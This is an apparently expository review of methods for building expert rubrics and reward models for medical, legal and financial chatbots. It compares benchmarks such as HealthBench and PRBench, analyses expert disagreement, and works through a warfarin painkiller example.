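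*SoK* (2026), a review of methods for grading legal answers, raises the further objection that the instructions to Claude made every aspect of an answer better or worse together. Real answers differ in which issues they cover, and rubrics are good at detecting that. Nobody had checked these rubrics against graded answers either. Two answers of different intended quality got the same points on a criterion about three quarters of the time, so the rubrics mostly didn't measure what had changed.

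Comparisons are probably the better choice for ranking answers by overall quality. Their advantage in time shrinks as the number of answers grows, because ten answers need only ten rubric scores but form 45 possible pairs. A developer who wants to know why a chatbot is failing will also learn little from a ranking.

### How three benchmarks collected their rubrics

The largest of the three, *HealthBench* (2025), is OpenAI's benchmark of 5,000 health conversations, each with its own rubric. The 262 physicians who worked on it cover 26 specialties. Each criterion in a rubric is worth between −10 and 10 points, with negative points for things an answer should not do. Physicians also made 60,896 judgments of whether answers met 34 criteria that apply to many conversations.

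Negative points change scores a lot. Suppose the hospital adds a criterion to the warfarin rubric that gives −10 points for recommending another anti-inflammatory drug. An answer that warns about bleeding and then suggests naproxen would score 5 out of 10 without this criterion and 5 − 10 = −5 with it.

Akyürek, Gosai and colleagues (2025) at the data company Scale AI built *PRBench*, which covers law and finance. They hired 182 professionals after checking their CVs and testing them. The lawyers had law degrees, and the finance experts had a master's degree, a CFA (a professional qualification for financial analysts) or at least six years' experience. Each expert wrote questions from their own practice, then 10 to 30 criteria for each question. A criterion had to test one thing, have a yes-or-no answer and contain all the information needed to judge it. The expert gave each criterion a severity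 level, such as "critically important", then chose a number within that level's range, such as 8 to 10 for "critically important". A second expert reviewed the work.

Wang and colleagues worked on a much smaller scale, with stricter rules. Their 38 experts covered finance, consulting, physics and chemistry, and averaged 5.24 years of experience after their last degree. Nobody could contribute more than five of the 80 tasks or use a language model at any stage. Each criterion needed a written justification and a weight from 1 (additional) to 4 (critical). Reviewers sent back 41.4% of the criteria for improvement.

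All three projects measured how often experts agree on whether an answer meets a criterion. PRBench and ProfBench report kappa, which corrects for chance agreement and is 0 for guessing and 1 for perfect agreement.

| | HealthBench | PRBench | ProfBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 262 | 182 | 38 |
| Tasks | 5,000 | 1,100 | 80 |
| Criteria | 48,562 | 19,356 | about 2,450 |
| Weights | −10 to 10 | −10 to 10 | 1 to 4 |
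| Agreement on whether an answer meets a criterion | unanimous in 77.5% of cases | kappa 0.589 | kappa 0.912 |

The HealthBench figure comes from *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026), which reanalysed the physicians' labels. The agreement is weaker than it sounds, because the physicians marked 77% of criteria as met, and two people ticking boxes at random at that rate would agree 65% of the time. Kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, is only about 0.36.

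In PRBench, independent experts accepted 93.9% of the criteria as valid, but when two experts applied the criteria to the same answers, their kappa was only 0.589. If met and unmet criteria were about equally common, the two experts agreed on roughly 79% of them. Lawyers and financiers seem to agree much more readily about what an answer should contain than about whether a given answer contains it. Politeness may explain part of the difference, since it's easier to approve a colleague's sensible-looking criterion than to argue with it.

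It isn't clear why ProfBench did so much better. Its criteria had been heavily revised, and many test whether the answer states a particular fact, while most of HealthBench's shared criteria require a judgment about what is appropriate. But within HealthBench, Borgohain and Mariathas found that this difference in wording, together with length, explained only about 1% of the disagreement.

### When a model drafts and physicians edit

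At 10 to 20 hours a task, the hospital could not write thousands of rubrics. Lyu, Wang and colleagues (2026) used a less laborious method in *ClinAlign*. GPT-5.1 picked out 7,034 medical questions from public preference data, each with two answers, and three physicians relabelled every pair. Individual physicians matched the original users' choices only 60% to 64% of the time, which is a good reason not to train a medical reward model on the public labels.

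GPT-5.1 then received the question, both answers and the physicians' majority choice, and drafted a rubric of 7 to 20 criteria. One physician flagged mistakes, vague wording and gaps. A second physician audited the changes, and if the two disagreed, the rubric went through another round of review. About 75% of the rubrics passed in the first round, and none needed more than three rounds.

The work took 111 physicians 632.2 hours and cost $15,172.80, or only 5.4 minutes and $2.16 per question. The average rubric went through 1.34 rounds with two physicians in each, so each reading took about two minutes, or less if the total includes the time spent labelling pairs. In that time a physician had to read a question, two answers and up to 20 criteria, so many of the approvals must have been quick.

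Lyu and colleagues also trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a small general model, with either the draft or the edited rubrics as the reward. The table gives its scores on HealthBench and on two parts of LLMEval-Med, another medical benchmark.

| Rubrics used in training | HealthBench, hard questions | HealthBench, all | Medical reasoning | Medical safety and ethics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.2 | 40.6 | 39.2 | 66.1 |
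| GPT-5.1 drafts | 21.2 | 46.9 | 39.2 | 85.3 |
| Physician-edited | 22.9 | 51.0 | 46.1 | 81.7 |

The drafts alone produced most of the gain on the hard questions. Editing added 4.1 points on HealthBench overall and 6.9 on reasoning, so it seems worth two dollars a question. Lyu and colleagues credit the physicians with making behaviour on safety-critical questions more consistent, but the safety score was 3.6 points lower with the edited rubrics. The drafts also relied on expert input, because GPT-5.1 had access to the physicians' preferred answers. The experiment therefore measures only the effect of editing, which is part of what the physicians contributed.

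The physicians' edits were also repetitive, so the team condensed them into 119 general principles, such as telling patients with possibly serious symptoms when to seek emergency care. GPT-5.1 turned the principles into new rubrics for the same questions. A model trained on these rubrics scored 24.4 on the hard questions and 51.1 overall, as good as one trained on the edited rubrics. This result warrants some caution because the principles sort questions by almost the same kinds of uncertainty as HealthBench's own labels.

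Editors may accept too much of a draft. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025) tested this on 410 crowdworkers doing subjective labelling tasks. Suggestions from a language model made them no faster, but made them more confident and moved their labels towards the model's. Language models looked far more accurate when measured against those labels, by as much as 0.56 on a scale from 0 to 1 for some labels. Physicians checking medical facts may be less swayed than crowdworkers, but probably not if they spend only two minutes on each rubric.

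Drafts can also have flaws that are hard to see. A survey of rubric methods, *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), warns that poor model-written rubrics can be worse than having none, and that rubrics from different models differ widely. *Xpertbench* (2026) adds that when a model writes the criteria, a judge may reward answers for matching the judge's own style. *SoK* reports that graders agreed less after a language model elaborated human-written rubrics, so adding detail doesn't necessarily help.

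Some projects leave experts out of this step. Cheng and colleagues had ChatGPT play the domain practitioners. In *Multidimensional Rubric-oriented Reward Model Learning via Geometric Projection Reference Constraints*, Jin, Li and colleagues (2025) had a language model write all the criteria for individual questions. Drafting and editing is a sensible compromise for the hospital if the hospital checks for anchoring. Physicians could write criteria for 50 questions before they see any draft, and the developers could then count how many of those criteria are missing from the edited drafts.

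### The ceiling set by disagreement

Whichever product the hospital buys, its physicians will sometimes disagree, and this limits how well any reward model can score against their labels. Suppose that every pair has a truly better answer, and that each physician picks it with probability a, independently of the others. Two physicians agree when both are right or both are wrong:

agreement = a² + (1 − a)²

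Solving for a gives

a = (1 + √(2 × agreement − 1)) / 2

With 80% agreement, 2 × 0.8 − 1 is 0.6, whose square root is 0.775, so a, the share of cases each physician gets right, is 0.887, or about 89%. A perfect judge, which always picks the better answer, would score only 89% against one physician's labels. A judge as accurate as a physician would score 80%, so a judge that scores between 80% and 89% is more accurate than the physician whose labels are used to grade it.

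Taking the majority vote of three physicians raises the ceiling:

| Agreement between two experts | Perfect judge's score against one expert | Against the majority of three |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 72% | 81% |
| 70% | 82% | 91% |
| 80% | 89% | 96% |
| 90% | 95% | 99% |

The physicians in *ClinAlign* fall in the 70% row. All three agreed on 55.2% of pairs. When they split two to one, one of the three possible pairings of physicians still agreed, so on average two physicians agreed about 70% of the time. If the assumptions hold, about 9% of the majority labels are wrong. Pooling also helped in *A Think Block Is Conditioning, Not a Plan* (2026), where a judge and four people graded the same 168 images. The judge's kappa was 0.53 to 0.58 against each person, but 0.73 against their majority.

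The assumption of independent errors is the easiest to violate. If every physician always picks the longer answer, they agree 100% of the time and the formula gives a ceiling of 100%. A perfect judge would score badly against their labels, and a program that counts words would score 100%. High agreement therefore doesn't show that the labels are right.

The formula also assumes that all pairs are equally hard. Suppose instead that 60% of pairs are obvious and the other 40% are coin flips. Two physicians agree on all of the obvious pairs and half of the rest, so their agreement is again 80%. But a perfect judge now scores only 80% against one physician, and a majority vote doesn't help, because the majority of three coin flips is still a coin flip. As long as errors are independent and physicians are equally good, uneven difficulty can only lower the ceiling, to somewhere between 80% and 89%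 when agreement is 80%. Real data look at least partly like this, since Borgohain and Mariathas found that physicians agree on clearly good and clearly bad answers and split on the borderline ones.

A judge model's low agreement with experts can come from disagreement among the experts or from the judge's own mistakes. In PRBench, GPT-4.1 agreed with the experts as well as they agreed with each other (0.605 against 0.589), so we can't tell from these labels whether a better judge would help. In ProfBench, the experts hardly disagreed, so mistakes by the judges explain why even the best one reached only 79.2% on macro-F1, a measure of agreement that gives equal weight to met and unmet criteria.

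### Error and legitimate difference

Sometimes two experts disagree and both are right by the standards of their own school or jurisdiction. No single correct label exists in these cases, but the methods above treat all disagreement as error.

In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) had three psychiatrists rate 360 chatbot answers on eight qualities, after a 90-minute session to align their standards. Only about 27% of the variation in ratings reflected differences between the answers. The psychiatrists disagreed most about hallucinations, suicide and self-harm, where consistency would seem to matter most.

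Interviews showed why. One quality the psychiatrists rated was how well an answer made clear the limits of what a chatbot can do. Psychiatrist C gave high marks only if the chatbot explicitly said that it was an AI and not a professional. Psychiatrist A was satisfied if it didn't claim to be therapy and suggested professional help. Of the 170 answers that A rated 4 out of 5, C rated 163 a 2. Averaging the two ratings gives those 163 answers a 3, which would lead the developers to think they are mediocre, although neither psychiatrist thought so.

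Asking for comparisons would have removed some of this disagreement. Psychiatrist C gave 92% of all the answers a score of 2, so C would have had no preference between most pairs on this quality, and A's preferences would have decided them. Some disagreement would have remained, because B marked down safe answers that were cold enough to make a patient close the chat, while A let them pass. Three psychiatrists are also too few to show how far these differences reflect schools of thought rather than individual judgment.

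The agreement rate can't distinguish disagreement between schools of thought from error. Suppose that psychiatrists divide equally into two schools, that members of the same school always agree, and that the schools prefer different answers on 40% of pairs. Two psychiatrists chosen at random then agree 80% of the time, as in the error example. But a judge that follows one school scores 100% against its members and 60% against everyone else, while a judge that applies each psychiatrist's own school can score 100% against all of them.

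When experts disagree because of random errors, averaging more labels brings the result closer to the truth, since the errors cancel. If they belong to two schools of thought, more labels only give a more precise estimate of each school's size, and a majority vote discards the smaller school's view. The ranking loss has the same problem. If 70% of physicians prefer answer A, the reward model learns a score gap of about 0.85 (since σ(0.85) ≈ 0.7), whether the other 30% misread the question or belong to a different school.

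To learn why physicians disagree, developers can show some pairs of responses to the same physician twice, a few weeks apart. If she contradicts herself, she made an error or the two responses are too close to rank. Nobody did this for HealthBench, but Borgohain and Mariathas cite a study in which pathologists re-examined biopsies with borderline abnormal cells and repeated their own diagnosis only 53% of the time. If each physician is consistent but they still disagree with each other, the developers should ask for their reasons and check whether their judgments differ by specialty, training or country.

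Some disagreement comes from unclear or incomplete questions. Physicians disagreed on 28.0% of HealthBench cases in which the question was ambiguous or left out information the user could have supplied, compared with 13.4% of cases in which the medical knowledge itself was uncertain and 13.2% of cases with no uncertainty. Missing information explains only about 3% of the overall variation, but it is easy to fix. For the warfarin question, the developers could add the patient's age, her dose and any history of bleeding.

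Akyürek and colleagues encouraged their experts to state the relevant jurisdiction in the question, partly to make the rubrics less subjective. Two employment lawyers may disagree about overtime pay because one practises in New York and the other in Texas, and naming the state removes that source of disagreement. Jin and colleagues note that medical guidelines also differ between regions and departments and change often, so each label should include the date, the place and the physician's specialty.

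When the schools still disagree on a fully specified question, the hospital has to adopt one school's standard openly, keep separate labels for each school, or accept both answers and drop the criterion that separates them.

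## Training a reward model for a specialised field

The hospital's developers can train their own reward model with a few thousand expert labels. That isn't much data for learning medicine, so nearly every method starts from an existing model, such as a general reward model or a language model trained on medical texts.

### General preferences first

Cheng and colleagues described a three-stage recipe in 2023. It is still a natural starting point, although their models are long out of date. Developers take a base language model, train it as a scalar reward model on general preferences, and then train it on preferences from the field. Cheng and colleagues used LLaMA-7B as the base model, and their general preferences were about 91,000 pairs that people had labelled for helpfulness or harmlessness.

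The general stage raised average accuracy on the field pairs kept for testing from 77.9% to 83.1%. Adding two more general datasets lowered it slightly, to 82.2%, so more general data doesn't always help. The benefit of the general stage also depended on the base model. Alpaca, a version of LLaMA trained to imitate GPT-3's answers, gained only 2.4 points.

Training on the field has a side effect, which is that the reward model forgets some of what it learned about general quality. To limit this, Cheng and colleagues added a second loss:

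loss = ranking loss + μ × imitation loss

The imitation loss is the usual next-word prediction loss, applied to the prompt and the preferred answer. With μ = 0.1, accuracy on the field pairs hardly changed (82.9%), and the reward model kept much more of its accuracy on general pairs. Accuracy on the field pairs fell noticeably with μ = 1.

The study's weak point is its data, because no expert wrote or labelled any of the field pairs. ChatGPT answered 13,000 everyday questions in each of four roles, playing a researcher for academia, a corporate manager for business, a talk show host for entertainment, and a poet for literature and art. In the business pairs, the manager's answer always counted as better, and the rejected answer came from another role or from the original question set. The prompt for the manager role specified a "decisive and passionate" style but did not mention accuracy.

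A reward model can therefore do well on this test by distinguishing a manager's tone from a comedian's. Consistent with this, accuracy was highest for entertainment (88.3%) and literature (84.9%), and lowest for academia (80.9%) and business (78.2%), whose answers are similar in length and readability. The test probably measures register more than expertise, so the general stage might help to a different degree in recognising sound medical answers.

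The Chinese legal pairs provide better evidence for the general stage. Huang and colleagues trained a scalar model on legal pairs, starting directly from Qwen3-8B, and it scored five points below Skywork's general reward model built on the same base.

### Merging with a model that knows the field

Open language models trained on field-specific texts are easier to find than expert preferences. Lin, Li and colleagues (2024), in *DogeRM*, combined such a model with a general reward model without any further training. If both started from the same pretrained model, their weights correspond one to one, and a developer can average them:

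merged weight = λ × field model's weight + (1 − λ) × reward model's weight

With λ = 0.35, a weight of 0.20 in the field model and 0.10 in the reward model becomes 0.135. This is equivalent to adding 35% of the changes from field training and 65% of the changes from preference training to the shared starting model. The output layer that produces the score comes from the reward model alone, since the field model doesn't have one.

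Lin and colleagues tested model merging in mathematics and programming. Merging a reward model based on LLaMA-2 with MAmmoTH, a maths model, raised accuracy on RewardBench's maths pairs from 68.2% to 85.2%. When the reward model picked the best of 16 answers to school maths problems, the share of correct picks rose from 35.3% to 40.5%. With models based on Mistral, accuracy on the maths pairs rose by 30 points but the best-of-16 result by only 2.4 points, so the benchmark gains overstate the practical gains. Accuracy on difficult chat pairs fell by two or three points in the merged LLaMA-2 models.

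Choosing λ takes a small set of labelled pairs from the field. Lin and colleagues tested training on such a set instead. Training on a small set of maths pairs improved accuracy on those same pairs but left accuracy on RewardBench's maths pairs almost unchanged, at 68.7%. They recommend a λ between 0.2 and 0.5, because larger values damage the reward model.

It's less clear that merging transfers knowledge of a field. The maths models improved accuracy on coding pairs by at least five points, about as much as the coding model did, so part of the gain may be better reasoning in general. A medical reward model also needs specific facts, such as that naproxen is dangerous with warfarin. Lin and colleagues didn't test merging in medicine, law or finance, and they didn't run any reinforcement learning.

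The two models must also share an architecture and a starting point. This requirement is less restrictive than it sounds, because Malik and colleagues found that a reward model works best for reinforcement learning when it is trained from the same starting model as the policy.

A later method also avoids labelling pairs in the new field, but it does involve training. *Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models* (2025) uses labelled pairs from one field and unlabelled text from another. Training teaches the reward model to separate good answers from bad ones in the labelled field, and also makes its internal representations of the two fields as similar as possible, so that the same separation should work in both. The method seems well suited to qualities that mean the same everywhere, such as whether an answer addresses the question, but badly suited to drug interactions, which have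 no counterpart in the other field.

### Legal pairs that reward abstention

Many professional chatbots answer from retrieved documents and should refuse when the documents don't contain the answer. General reward models can be very bad at recognising correct refusals. On ContextualJudgeBench, a general benchmark of response pairs for such chatbots, one Skywork reward model preferred the correct refusal in only 2% of the relevant pairs.

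*Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention* (Franzone, Noël and colleagues, 2026) describes a cheap way to make training pairs for legal reward models. The researchers started with 100 expert-written questions about criminal law in the Australian state of Victoria, each with a reference answer and the passage that supports it. For each question, they assembled six sets of ten passages. Three sets contained the supporting passage and nine distractors. The other three contained only distractors, and the researchers excluded every passage on the same topic from these sets so that the answer wouldn't appear in them.

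The distractor passages were chosen at random, by keyword search, or by similarity of meaning. Random distractors are easy to spot. When the supporting passage was missing, the models writing the answers correctly refused 95% of the time with random distractors, but only 74% of the time with distractors found by search.

Four open models answered every question with every set of passages, which gave 2,400 answers. A fifth model, GPT-OSS-120B, labelled them. The researchers then compared every two answers to the same question and passages. When the passages contained the answer, they applied these tests in order and stopped at the first difference:

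1. An attempt to answer beats a refusal.
2. An answer that the passages support beats one that they don't.
3. An answer that agrees with the reference answer beats one that doesn't.
4. A complete answer beats an incomplete one.

When the passages didn't contain the answer, a refusal ranked above any attempt, and no other criterion counted. Dropping ties left 1,220 pairs. The criteria place support from the passages above correctness, so a well-supported answer with the wrong legal conclusion ranks above a correct one that makes an unsupported side claim. This order is defensible for a tool whose users check the documents, but a lawyer might well put correctness first.

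In 957 of the pairs (78%), the preference depends only on whether to answer, while 56 pairs depend on correctness and 38 on completeness. The reward model is therefore specialised for law mostly because the documents are legal.

### How answer length affected the training

Franzone and colleagues trained their models with DPO and scored each answer by the probability that the trained model gave it. The logarithm of that probability is a sum over tokens (words or pieces of words), so it falls as the answer gets longer. Refusals in the legal pairs averaged about 11 tokens and the answers paired with them about 100. If every token contributed −1, a refusal of average length would score about −11 and an answer of average length about −100, regardless of content. The researchers used the average per token when testing on the legal pairs, but DPO itself uses the sum.

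To remove the difference in length, Ministral-8B rewrote the shorter response in each lopsided pair. Where the passages lacked the answer, it expanded a one-line refusal into two or three sentences explaining what was missing. Where the passages contained the answer, it replaced the mistaken refusal with a confident answer invented without looking at the passages. It turned bare replies such as "No." into slightly longer answers that were still incomplete.

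The table gives the percentage pairwise accuracy on the legal pairs. The general contextual pairs are 1,600 training pairs from ContextualJudgeBench, which isn't about law.

| Training pairs | Ministral-8B | Gemma 2-2B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 59.3 | 61.8 |
| Legal | 61.9 | 63.6 |
| General contextual | 67.6 | 66.4 |
| Legal + general contextual | 66.0 | 65.7 |
| Length-balanced legal | 81.8 | 81.1 |
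| Length-balanced legal + general contextual | 84.9 | 81.4 |

The original legal pairs helped less than non-legal pairs, and length balancing seems to have fixed the problem. But the researchers also rewrote the test pairs to balance their lengths, and they tested every model in the table on the rewritten pairs, including the models trained on the original ones. Part of the increase from 61.9% to 81.8% therefore comes from training on pairs made in the same way as the test pairs.

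The rewriting also replaced the needless refusals, which were the rejected answers in half of the original pairs, with invented answers. Refusals now appear almost only as the preferred answer, so a scorer that always favours them gets those pairs right without using the passages. In most of the remaining pairs, Ministral-8B wrote the rejected answer and a larger model wrote the preferred one, so a scorer could also succeed by recognising which model wrote each answer.

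ContextualJudgeBench's unmodified test pairs give a fairer check. Ministral-8B scored 56.8% on them before training, 73.7% after training on the general pairs with the original legal pairs, and 72.7% after training on the general pairs with the balanced legal pairs, so balancing did not help there. However, the model trained on the balanced mixture did not favour refusals too much, probably because the general pairs still included needless refusals. It rejected needless refusals in 93% of the relevant pairs and preferred justified ones in 78%, up from 30%.

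The legal test is also small, with 156 pairs, and the scores in the table pool these with 124 development pairs. On the 156 alone, the best training mixture raised Ministral-8B's score from 56.4% to 91.7%. Training it only to imitate the preferred answers reached 58.3%, so nearly all the gain came from contrasting good answers with bad ones. But Franzone and colleagues divided the data by question, so the 156 pairs come from only about ten questions, which widens the margin of error. Only 18 of the pairs test anything other than whether to refuse.

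No lawyer checked the labels on the answers. Three more language models relabelled everything, and 91.7% of the preferences stayed the same while 1.2% reversed. Most of the preferences depend only on distinguishing a refusal from an answer, which any model can do, so this consistency is limited evidence that the labels are accurate. Agreement among the four models on whether the passages supported an answer, measured by kappa, was only 0.38.

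The reward model also improved on some American law. On 500 yes-or-no questions about US housing statutes, Ministral-8B rose from 54.2% to 70.4%. Before training, it answered "yes" almost every time. Afterwards, it was right on 60.7% of the questions whose answer is yes and 74.2% of those whose answer is no. Those two rates imply an overall accuracy of about 67%, so the 70.4% may come from a different run. On 117 bar exam questions it gained 4.3 points, well within the margin of error, and two Qwen models gained less than three points on either test. The evidence for transfer between legal systems is therefore mostly that one model stopped answering "yes" to almost every question.

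Omissions remained the hardest problem. Even the best model was right on only half of the general question-answering pairs that tested completeness. In a review of 40 of its errors, 55% were cases where it preferred an answer that gave the main conclusion but left out exceptions or qualifications. This is a serious gap, because remembering the exceptions is a large part of a lawyer's job.

### Labelling each step

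A process reward model scores each step, so it can catch a mistake even when the final answer is right. Labelling the steps is the obstacle, because a physician who takes two minutes to compare two answers would need far longer to mark ten steps in each.

A common way to score reasoning steps without an expert is to have a language model finish the reasoning from each step several times and count how often it reaches the known answer. If six of eight continuations succeed, the step scores 0.75. This score can misjudge whether a step is sound. *Med-PRM* (Yun, Sohn and colleagues, 2025) points out that a valid early step gets a low score when the question is hard and the continuations fail for other reasons. On multiple-choice questions, a bad step can also get a high score, because a continuation can recover from the error or guess the answer.

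Fin-PRM, the process reward model for finance, combines this method with a judge. Zhu and colleagues gave each step three scores between 0 and 1:

- importance, the share of eight continuations that reach the right answer
- quality, a judge's view of whether the step is coherent and logical
- accuracy, the average of two yes-or-no verdicts by the same judge, one on the reasoning and one on the facts

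The judge could look up facts in definitions that a language model had extracted from expert-written explanations of the exam questions. These explanations already existed, so they cost the project nothing.

A weighted average then combines the three scores, with each score's weight proportional to e raised to that score, so higher scores count for more. Suppose a step gets 0.5 for importance, 0.8 for quality and 0 for accuracy. A plain average would be 0.43, below the cut-off of 0.5. The weights here are 0.34, 0.46 and 0.21, and the weighted average is 0.53, so a step that failed both accuracy checks enters the training data as a good one. This can't happen often, because the same judge gives the quality score and would rarely praise a step it considers wrong. But favouring the highest score seems backwards for a field where a single false fact can ruin the answer.

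Zhu and colleagues also labelled each solution as a whole. A solution scores 1 for a correct final answer, plus 1.5 times the share of relevant financial concepts it mentions, and counts as good if its total is above 1.25. A solution with a correct answer therefore has to mention more than a sixth of the concepts to count as good, and one with an incorrect answer more than five sixths.

Yun and colleagues used a simpler method for medicine. They collected questions mainly from US medical licensing exams, sampled 16 chains of reasoning for each, and retrieved relevant guidelines and literature. A large language model then used the documents, the question and the correct answer to mark each step right or wrong. They report that these labels match physicians' judgments more closely than labels based on continuations do. The training data cost less than $20. The resulting 8-billion-parameter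 reward model also receives retrieved documents when it scores new answers, which partly addresses most scorers' lack of access to outside sources.

In some fields, the rules are precise enough for programmed checks to replace a judge. For example, published guidelines for assessing whether flaws in a medical study could have biased its results lay out the decisions in order, and *Beyond Outcome Verification* applies fixed, programmed checks to each step. Rewarding the steps gave up to 6.5% higher F1 (a measure that balances missed cases against false alarms) than rewarding only the final verdict.

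### Combining the step scores

To rank whole answers, developers have to combine each answer's step scores into one number. Suppose the hospital's chatbot reasons about the warfarin question in four steps and wrongly states in the third that naproxen is safe. The steps score 0.95, 0.95, 0.05 and 0.90. A clumsier but correct line of reasoning scores 0.70 on every step.

| Rule | Chain with the naproxen error | Clumsy correct chain |
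|---|---|---|
| Average step score | 0.71 | 0.70 |
| Lowest step score | 0.05 | 0.70 |

The average step score slightly favours the dangerous answer. Med-PRM uses the lowest step score, which suits medicine, although one unfairly low score can make a good answer rank too low. Fin-PRM adds the average step score to its score for the whole solution. Zhu and colleagues found that weighting the two equally worked best, and that step scores alone did consistently worse.

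Developers can also use weighted voting, which adds up the scores of answers that reach the same conclusion and picks the conclusion with the highest total. Suppose four answers recommend paracetamol and score 0.6 each, while one recommends naproxen and scores 0.95. Best-of-n picks naproxen, whereas weighted voting picks paracetamol by 2.4 to 0.95. A single overrated answer therefore has less effect on the result.

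### What the step scores gain

With 64 answers per question, Med-PRM averaged 72.6% across seven medical tests using best-of-n and 73.5% using the weighted vote. Llama 3.1 8B, a general model of the same size, scored 64.8% with one answer per question. Part of that difference comes from sampling 64 answers and fine-tuning the policy. An earlier medical process reward model, with labels based on continuations, reached 69.5% and 71.1%, respectively, with the same two methods.

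In finance, Fin-PRM beat a majority vote by more than five points when choosing among 16 answers, while a maths process reward model of similar size did worse than the vote. Zhu and colleagues also used Fin-PRM for reinforcement learning with GRPO, a method that compares each answer's score with those of other answers to the same prompt. The resulting model scored 70.5% on the Chinese finance questions, 3.3 points more than when only a correct final answer was rewarded. Zhu and colleagues put this gain at 5.2 points in an earlier version of the paper.

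Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2026) built a stricter test of whether such models find errors, *MedPRMBench*. They used language models to insert 14 kinds of error, such as an omitted safety check or an invented test result, into correct medical reasoning, and 86 physicians reviewed the results. The benchmark's score is the average of two F1 scores, one for finding wrong steps and one for recognising correct ones.

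| Model | Score | Wrong steps caught (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B trained on the benchmark's training set | 86.6 | 75.7 |
| GPT-5.4 as judge | 75.4 | 79.0 |
| Best maths process reward model | 62.7 | 31.7 |
| Qwen3-8B as judge, no training | 57.5 | 60.4 |
| Med-PRM | 56.1 | 83.8 |

Of these models, Med-PRM caught the most wrong steps, but it also flagged many correct ones. The trained Qwen3-8B beat a far larger general judge by 11 points, the best result for specialised training in any of these studies. But the same procedure produced the errors in its training set and in the test, which gave it an advantage similar to that of the length-balanced legal models.

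The physicians' review improved the training data. Without it, the share of wrong steps caught fell from 76.7% to 70.1% on average over three runs, and the share of flawless solutions with at least one false alarm rose from 2.1% to 5.6%. The review may be more valuable than these figures show, because Zheng and colleagues accepted a physician's correction only if at least two of three language models agreed, and they dropped 1,600 questions where the models didn't. In some of those, the physician probably knew something the models did not.

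Omissions were again the hardest errors to catch. The trained model caught 97.5% of altered numbers but only 68.8% of missing safety checks and 53.4% of missing prerequisite steps. Including solutions with missing safety checks in the training data, instead of similar solutions with other errors, raised the share of missing safety checks caught by 20 percentage points.

Finding errors well didn't make the model much better at choosing answers. For each of three policies, Zheng and colleagues used it to select among 64 answers to each medical exam question. Weighting the votes by its scores beat an unweighted majority vote in all six comparisons, but by only 0.24 to 1.10 points. Best-of-n with the same scores did worse than the majority vote in five of the six. Fin-PRM did much better when its scores alone chose the answer, perhaps because it was also trained on whether the final answer was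 right, or because it chose among only 16 answers and so had fewer chances to pick one it overrated.

### Which route is worth its cost

A developer should compare every way of training a reward model with a strong general-purpose language model that judges answers with a reference answer in view, since the latter needs no training. The lawyers in Yang and colleagues' study took just under two minutes per comparison. At that pace, labelling 10,000 pairs once each would take 320 hours, and would cost $32,000 if physicians did it for $100 an hour. A fine-tuning run that scores eight answers to each of 10,000 questions needs 80,000 judge calls. At one cent per call, that is $800 per run, so the labels would cost as much as 40 runs.

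Expert pairs are therefore hard to justify as a way of saving money. They make sense if the physicians agree with one another and the local test shows that the judges disagree with them about something important. In that case, the developers should train on general preferences first and keep a small imitation loss.

If a judge is accurate enough but too slow or expensive, a team can train a small reward model on its scores. Jin and colleagues did this for medicine. A strong judge scored answers from 1 to 5 on several dimensions, such as the quality of the information, using criteria written by a model. The reward model learned to predict each score from the question, the answer and a description of the dimension. A Qwen3-32B policy trained with it scored 62.7 on HealthBench, about 45% higher than before, though fine-tuning on the best answers also contributed to the gain. Jin and colleagues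 say their approach cut the cost of expert labour by over 90%, but they don't report the hours. A reward model trained this way also reproduces the judge's mistakes, so it is only worth training when there are many answers to score.

Merging takes little work if a suitable field model exists. The developers can try a dozen values of λ in an afternoon on the pairs from their local test, as long as they set some pairs aside to check the value they choose. Merging hasn't yet been shown to work in medicine or law, so they have little reason to expect much from it there.

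Pairs that teach abstention probably bring the most benefit for the effort when a chatbot answers from documents. The hospital needs questions whose supporting passages it already knows. Removing a passage makes abstention the correct response, so nobody has to label it. Franzone and colleagues ran all their experiments in 88 hours on one graphics processor. The developers should include needless refusals among the rejected answers and test on pairs that no model has rewritten.

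Step scores suit work with known final answers and steps that someone can check, such as financial calculations or dosing. The baseline to beat is a majority vote over the same answers, which needs no reward model. Voting doesn't work for a contract summary or a letter to a patient, because no two answers are the same. These tasks also have no known final answer, so steps can't be labelled by whether continuations from them reach it, and a judge or a physician would have to mark every step.

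## Scoring answers against expert rubrics and known answers

Developers usually score open-ended work, such as a contract summary or a letter to a patient, against a rubric. Some professional questions have a known answer, such as a diagnosis or a debt ratio, which a short program can sometimes check without a reward model. Many recent training runs combine rubric scores with checks against known answers.

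### Turning a rubric into a reward

Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, give the standard formula. A judge decides whether the answer meets each criterion, and the reward is the share of the total weight that the answer earns:

reward = sum of the weights of the criteria met / sum of all the weights

Dividing by the total keeps every reward between 0 and 1, however many criteria the rubric has. An essential criterion has a weight of 1.0, an important one 0.7 and an optional one 0.3. A pitfall, which is a common mistake, has a weight of 0.9, and an answer earns it by avoiding the mistake.

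The table applies these weights to the warfarin question. Answer A advises against ibuprofen and suggests paracetamol. The naproxen answer also advises against ibuprofen and asks about the patient's dose, but then recommends naproxen. The evasive answer only tells her to ask a pharmacist.

| Criterion | Category | Answer A | Naproxen answer | Evasive answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warns about serious bleeding | Essential | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0 |
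| Names a safer painkiller | Important | 0.7 | 0 | 0 |
| Asks about her warfarin dose | Optional | 0 | 0.3 | 0 |
| Doesn't recommend an anti-inflammatory drug | Pitfall | 0.9 | 0 | 0.9 |
| Total out of 2.9 | | 2.6 | 1.3 | 0.9 |
| Reward | | 0.90 | 0.45 | 0.31 |

The naproxen answer could put the patient in hospital, yet it earns half as much as answer A and more than the harmless evasive answer. A rubric from the medical dataset of Gunjal and colleagues has the same weakness. The question is how much sodium bicarbonate to give a 65 kg man with dangerously acidic blood in the first four hours. A standard formula gives 780 units, but the reference answer recommends only about 150, because correcting the acidity too fast is risky. An answer that recommends 780 units, about five times the reference dose, still meets the criteria for applying the formula, using the patient's data and interpreting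 his blood test. With the category weights, it earns 2.0 out of 5.3, or 0.38.

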